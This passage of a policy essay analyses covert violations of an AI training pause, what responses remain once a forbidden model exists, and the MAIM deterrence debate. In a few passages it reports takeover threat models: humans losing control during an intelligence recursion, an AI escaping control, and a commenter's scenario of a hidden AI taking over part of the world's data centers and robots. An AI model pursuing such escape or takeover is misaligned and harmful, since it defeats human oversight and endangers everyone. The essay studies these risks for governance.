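Secret nuclear programs pose a similar problem. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb secretly, including AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others detect it. They score each side on an invented index, with concealment starting at 20 and detection at 50, and the chance of detection depends on the difference between the two scores.

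Concealment improves continuously because commercial demand drives the underlying technology, while detection improves in steps because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991 led to stronger IAEA inspections. If detection gets ordinary upgrades in years three and seven and concealment technology doubles every three years, concealment overtakes detection after a little more than six years.

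Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance each year that some state makes a secret attempt, or half an attempt per decade on average. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, with ordinary upgrades and with a "moonshot" of three larger upgrades in years one, three and six.

| Concealment technology doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
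| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In the fastest case, about four-fifths of attempts go undetected, and even the moonshot hardly helps. If more states try because detection is poor, the expected number of undetected attempts in this case rises to 1.44 with ordinary upgrades and 0.90 with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog conclude that at this pace governments would do better to restrict the enabling technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

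Allison and Herzog count a detected program as stopped, so their model leaves out response time and the possibility that no one would act. Gan includes the response but keeps the cost and quality of monitoring fixed throughout the three-year pause, although better sensors could arrive during that time and extend the pause. Both models rely on invented scales, and Allison and Herzog describe their index as an aid to analysis, not a forecasting tool.

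Their most useful result for an AI agreement is that, when concealment is improving quickly, introducing a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making the upgrade twice as large. In Gan's example, monitoring equipment that arrived two years into the pause would have less than half as long to find a violation as equipment ready on the first day.

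## Arguments about what follows when the run finishes first

Gan's model and Allison and Herzog's both assume that a government that finds a violation can respond effectively. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé warned arms controllers against taking this for granted. At the time, the debate over a nuclear test ban focused mostly on detecting secret tests. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a government that expects to discourage, get around or absorb the reaction.

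In an earlier study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé examined four consequences that a violator might face: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé later concluded that world opinion would achieve little because public memory is short. He also thought that sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might not want to risk its other policies over something that had already happened.

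Iklé also doubted that restoring the old situation would deter anyone. A violator that expects nothing worse gains if it goes undetected and loses nothing if it is caught. The inspection-game formula likewise requires a 100% chance of detection to deter a violator that loses nothing when caught. Iklé therefore wanted punitive measures as well, such as a lasting military buildup, and thought the injured country had to show beforehand that it would accept the expense and the risk.

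For AI, restoring the situation before the agreement could hurt a violator more than Iklé assumed. In Gan's example, a return to racing punishes the cheater because both countries are much better off pausing. But a response that comes after training ends can't fully restore the earlier situation, because the violator still has a model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### What the violator still has

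The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. They fit on a portable drive and take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Once a copy is stored elsewhere, bombing the data center would destroy the chips but not the model.

However, the copy is useless until someone runs it, which also takes chips. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third as many as training on a token takes. Suppose the model has 35 billion active parameters, like Microsoft's, and runs on H100s at 10% of their peak speed, because memory limits how fast they can generate text. Each chip then produces about 1,400 tokens a second, enough to run about 29 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

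| H100s the violator still has | Copies it can run at once |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 460 |
| 1,000 | about 29,000 |
| 100,000 | about 2.9 million |

Sixteen H100s have just enough memory to hold the weights, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own that many without declaring them. A dangerous model might well be larger and need more chips per copy.

Destroying the data center after the run finishes would still limit what the violator can do. A violator that loses 99,000 of its 100,000 chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model and would need 100 times as long to train a successor. It could still run 29,000 copies, and whether that is a tolerable risk depends on what the model can do.

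### Is a late discovery too late?

People who believe it is too late to respond once the run finishes usually have in mind AI that does AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an *intelligence recursion*. They fear that a country with sole access to the resulting superintelligence could design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. Humans could also lose control of the AI during the recursion, and then even a government that wanted to back down might be unable to.

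This view assumes more computing power than it may seem to. Hendrycks's example of a recursion, quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), involves thousands of AIs, and by the calculation above, 200 H100s could run more than 5,000 copies. But AI researchers, like human ones, also need chips to test their ideas, probably far more than they need for thinking. By the rule of thumb applied to Plan A, a project with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would take more than a decade to get from automated coding to superintelligence. A late discovery is therefore fatal in this way only if the violator has an enormous stock of chips or its AI finds methods that need far fewer.

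The opposing view assumes a less powerful model. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide variety of tasks as well as humans, would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to apply AGI to valuable tasks more cheaply than other methods could do them, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The routes to power that Stokes examines include faster economic growth and new military capabilities, and both would normally require factories and equipment that take time to build.

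In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that even superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. AI may improve without a sudden jump, so that no country gets far ahead. Rivals may also steal the leading model, and they may be able to protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against an attack.

One commenter on Plan A similarly argued that a covert project's superintelligence would have to build robots, use them to build better robots, and then produce chips and drones, unless it could build invincible weapons in a basement. In a world without much advanced computing or robotics, other countries would very likely notice and bomb the project. The commenter thought Plan A was more vulnerable because it fills the world with data centers and robots, and a hidden AI could plan how to take over a few percent of them instead of building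 its own.

| | Too late | Still in time |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Improve itself without human help, or disable a rival's nuclear forces | Match people at most tasks, or somewhat exceed them |
| Computing needed after the run | Little, or a large stock the violator already has | A large amount, much of it still to be acquired |
| Industry needed | None before the decisive step | Factories, robots and weapons |
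| What outsiders might see | Perhaps nothing | Construction, purchases and power use |

Neither side says how many chips would be enough, so the disagreement is hard to settle. It is also mostly about military dominance, which some harms don't require. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon could do so on the 16 chips in the first row of the earlier table. Finding such a model after it has been copied may well be too late, however long factories take to build. A bid for dominance would probably leave rivals more time, unless the industry it needs already exists.

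### What each response can still achieve

The US think tank NIPP (2021) lists inaction first among possible responses to an arms control violation, before accommodation and a renegotiated agreement. These three responses become more tempting once a training run is over, because the others can achieve less. The times below are rough estimates.

| Response | Time to take effect | Before the run ends | After the run ends | Main risk |
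|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Months | Can preserve a lead | Can match the model but not remove it | A renewed race |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Usually too slow | Can limit the chips available to run the model | The coalition breaks up |
| Deletion with inspection | Weeks, if the violator cooperates | Can stop the run | Can't rule out hidden copies | False reassurance |
| Sabotage | Days, after long preparation | Delays the run | Disrupts use of the model | Retaliation |
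| Military strikes | Hours or days, if the site is known | Can stop the run at that site | Reduce how widely the model can run | War |

A country that kept its chips and staff could resume development as soon as its leaders decided to, though matching the violator's model would probably take months. If it had dismantled its chips, it might need years. Resuming would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and its leaders may fear that race too much to resume, as in Gan's model.

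Sanctions are too slow to stop a one-month run. The United Nations sanctions on Iran took a month just to return in 2025. Sanctions on chips could still help after the run, because a violator with a finished model needs chips to run more copies and to replace chips that wear out. Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Broader sanctions need a coalition. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in changing North Korea's decisions during its first nuclear crisis. But Roberts found that states have little interest in enforcing an agreement when the violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little concern about North Korea, and East Asian members showed little concern about Iraq. A project to build superintelligence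 might alarm every state, but only if they all believed that was its goal.

Deleting a model takes seconds, but inspectors may need weeks to gain access, and they can't prove that no copy survives. If they arrive during training, they can stop the run and take control of the saved versions at the site. If they arrive after it finishes, their most useful work may be to find and register the violator's chips, so that a hidden copy can't run on a large scale. The staff would still have what they learned, so the same team could probably repeat the run faster.

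Sabotage during training mainly causes delay, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. After the run, an attacker could disrupt the chips running the model but could not reach a copy stored offline.

Stealing the model is another possible response, but it works only after training. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI technology if China develops it first. A successful theft could restore the balance between the two countries within hours, which no other response can do. But two governments would then have the dangerous model, and theft wouldn't help if the AI had already escaped human control. Theft would also take long preparation, and Stokes acknowledges that it has been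 decades since the United States organized its intelligence agencies to gather technological secrets.

A military strike is the fastest way to disable a known data center, but it is useless against a site that nobody has found. The violator may also have stored a copy of the model elsewhere, even if the model is unfinished. Striking a nuclear power would also risk nuclear war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

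In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that relies on acting before a dangerous project is complete. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence that could dominate it. Large data centers are vulnerable, so a state that tried to build one would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. They called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

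Responses would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and perhaps eventually to attacks on other targets. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The main red line would be an intelligence recursion.

MAIM relies on sabotage that must come before a rival gains a decisive advantage, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. The strategy therefore depends heavily on how long a recursion would take. MIRI objects that the "breakout" distance is extremely short, because the AI systems that automate ordinary programming could soon automate AI research too. If so, a red line at recursion would be drawn about as late as possible.

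Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, not the days or weeks that MIRI's David Abecassis fears. The difference may be due to computing power. Forethought estimates about two weeks for the data centers that Plan A would allow by 2033, while a project with few chips could take years. Even several months might not be enough, since A and B's monitors in the opening example needed nine months to detect and respond to a violation.

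Wildeford and Delaney add that AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a country could advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines can deter even if they are somewhat vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has yet brought down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a rival might not notice a recursion, while everyone would notice a national blackout.

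Inspections would make recursion easier to see, and MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs to know that its rival has crossed the line before it can credibly threaten to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage is good enough to start with, since most AI companies have poor security. They think inspections could supplement it later.

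Iklé's "tails we're even" applies here too. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who pointed out that a country loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the country would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that pressing ahead would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. Their response is a better argument that MAIM would slow a determined country than that it would deter one, though they doubt any state would pursue superintelligence at all costs.

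Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. Sabotage could lead to a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to attack would not be credible.

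These arguments concern projects that rivals can find. Hendrycks and Khoja base their case on data centers that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. A covert project with tens of thousands of chips could be much smaller. MAIM is therefore better suited to an open race, or to an open breakout from a treaty, than to a covert breakout.

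### The 2026 proposal to prepare for strikes

Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, was a national security official in the Obama administration. The report came out on August 27, 2026, and drew wide press coverage in September for its discussion of attacks on Chinese data centers. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Military strikes could come before China achieved AGI, or afterward against the data centers running it. Stokes also considers sabotage, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

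CNAS's formal recommendations are milder than the headlines. CNAS calls for a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, better ways to track the inputs to AGI, and diplomatic channels with China. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reports that the arms analyst William Hartung called the plans reckless because they could lead to war between two nuclear powers. It also reports that Chinese state media equated attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism.

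MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international moratorium. Stokes discusses strikes in a world without such an agreement, where China would have broken no rule. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, although neither country has nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

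Stokes's own analysis gives reasons for restraint. If AGI doesn't automatically bring dominance, a strike would risk nuclear war to prevent a loss that might never occur. The report also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, so American leaders might have to order a strike based on a disputed estimate. Running the exercise in advance would at least show them the gaps in their knowledge.

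### What designers can do if detection may come late

MIRI would move the red line to an earlier and more visible stage, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. A treaty could treat an undeclared cluster as a violation, whether or not anyone had used it for training. In the opening example, the run took four months and the monitors needed nine to detect it. If gathering the chips and preparing the site took another 12 months, the violation would begin 16 months before the end of the run. The same monitors would then detect it seven months before the run ended, provided they could find idle chips as quickly as they could find a training run.

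Acting earlier usually means acting on weaker evidence. An unexplained cluster might belong to a company that keeps poor records. How sure a government needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost:

**probability needed to act = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + harm prevented if the alarm is true)**

Suppose a forbidden model would do $10 billion worth of harm and any of three responses would prevent all of it.

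| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing 100,000 chips for a week | $24 million | 0.2% |
| Destroying a data center with 100,000 chips | $5 billion | 33% |
| A strike that leads to a limited war | $100 billion | 91% |

If only one search method has flagged a building, the 9% chance of a violation calculated earlier would justify the pause but not the other two. Monitors can't remotely pause the chips at a hidden site, so the low-stakes first step there would be to demand an inspection.

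The result depends heavily on the stakes. If the model would do $10 trillion of harm, a 1% chance of a violation would justify the limited war. Leaders who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic could therefore justify attacking to themselves on very little evidence. But a nuclear war might do as much harm as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, which would raise the required probability to 50%.

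A mistaken accusation also makes the next one less credible. Roberts notes that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after attacks on its embassies in Africa, and apparently failed to persuade critics that the plant was involved in weapons work. Partly because of such cases, many allies came to distrust American evidence of other countries' violations. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would regard as "authoritative and impartial", which for AI might mean findings from a joint technical body.

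Lower caps would make the first illegal run less dangerous. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a violator would exceed a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three days but would need nine and a half months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. If models become dangerous only at the higher figure, monitors could miss the first violation and still have months to prevent the dangerous one. But everyone would have to give up the useful models between those two figures. Monitors would also have more sites to investigate, and smaller ones, and the cap would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

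Governments can respond faster if they agree in advance on what to do. For example, a treaty could give an accused state ten days to admit inspectors, after which the other members would stop selling it chips unless they voted not to. But an automatic response would take effect even after a false alarm. A violator can also use precise rules to work out how far it can safely go, which is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja see some value in ambiguity. Automatic rules are therefore better suited to steps that governments can reverse, such as pauses and embargoes, than to military strikes.

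The remaining option is to be ready for a model that nobody stopped. Governments could make their nuclear command systems harder to attack, fix weaknesses in important software and prepare for biological attacks. These measures would help even if monitors never found the project. But they are expensive to maintain against a threat that may never appear, and defenders without access to the forbidden model would have to guess what it could do.

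A paused country could also keep chips, staff and research plans ready so it could resume development quickly. This would make its threat to restart more convincing, but it would shorten its breakout time. Its rivals would struggle to tell whether it was preparing to respond to a violation or to commit one.
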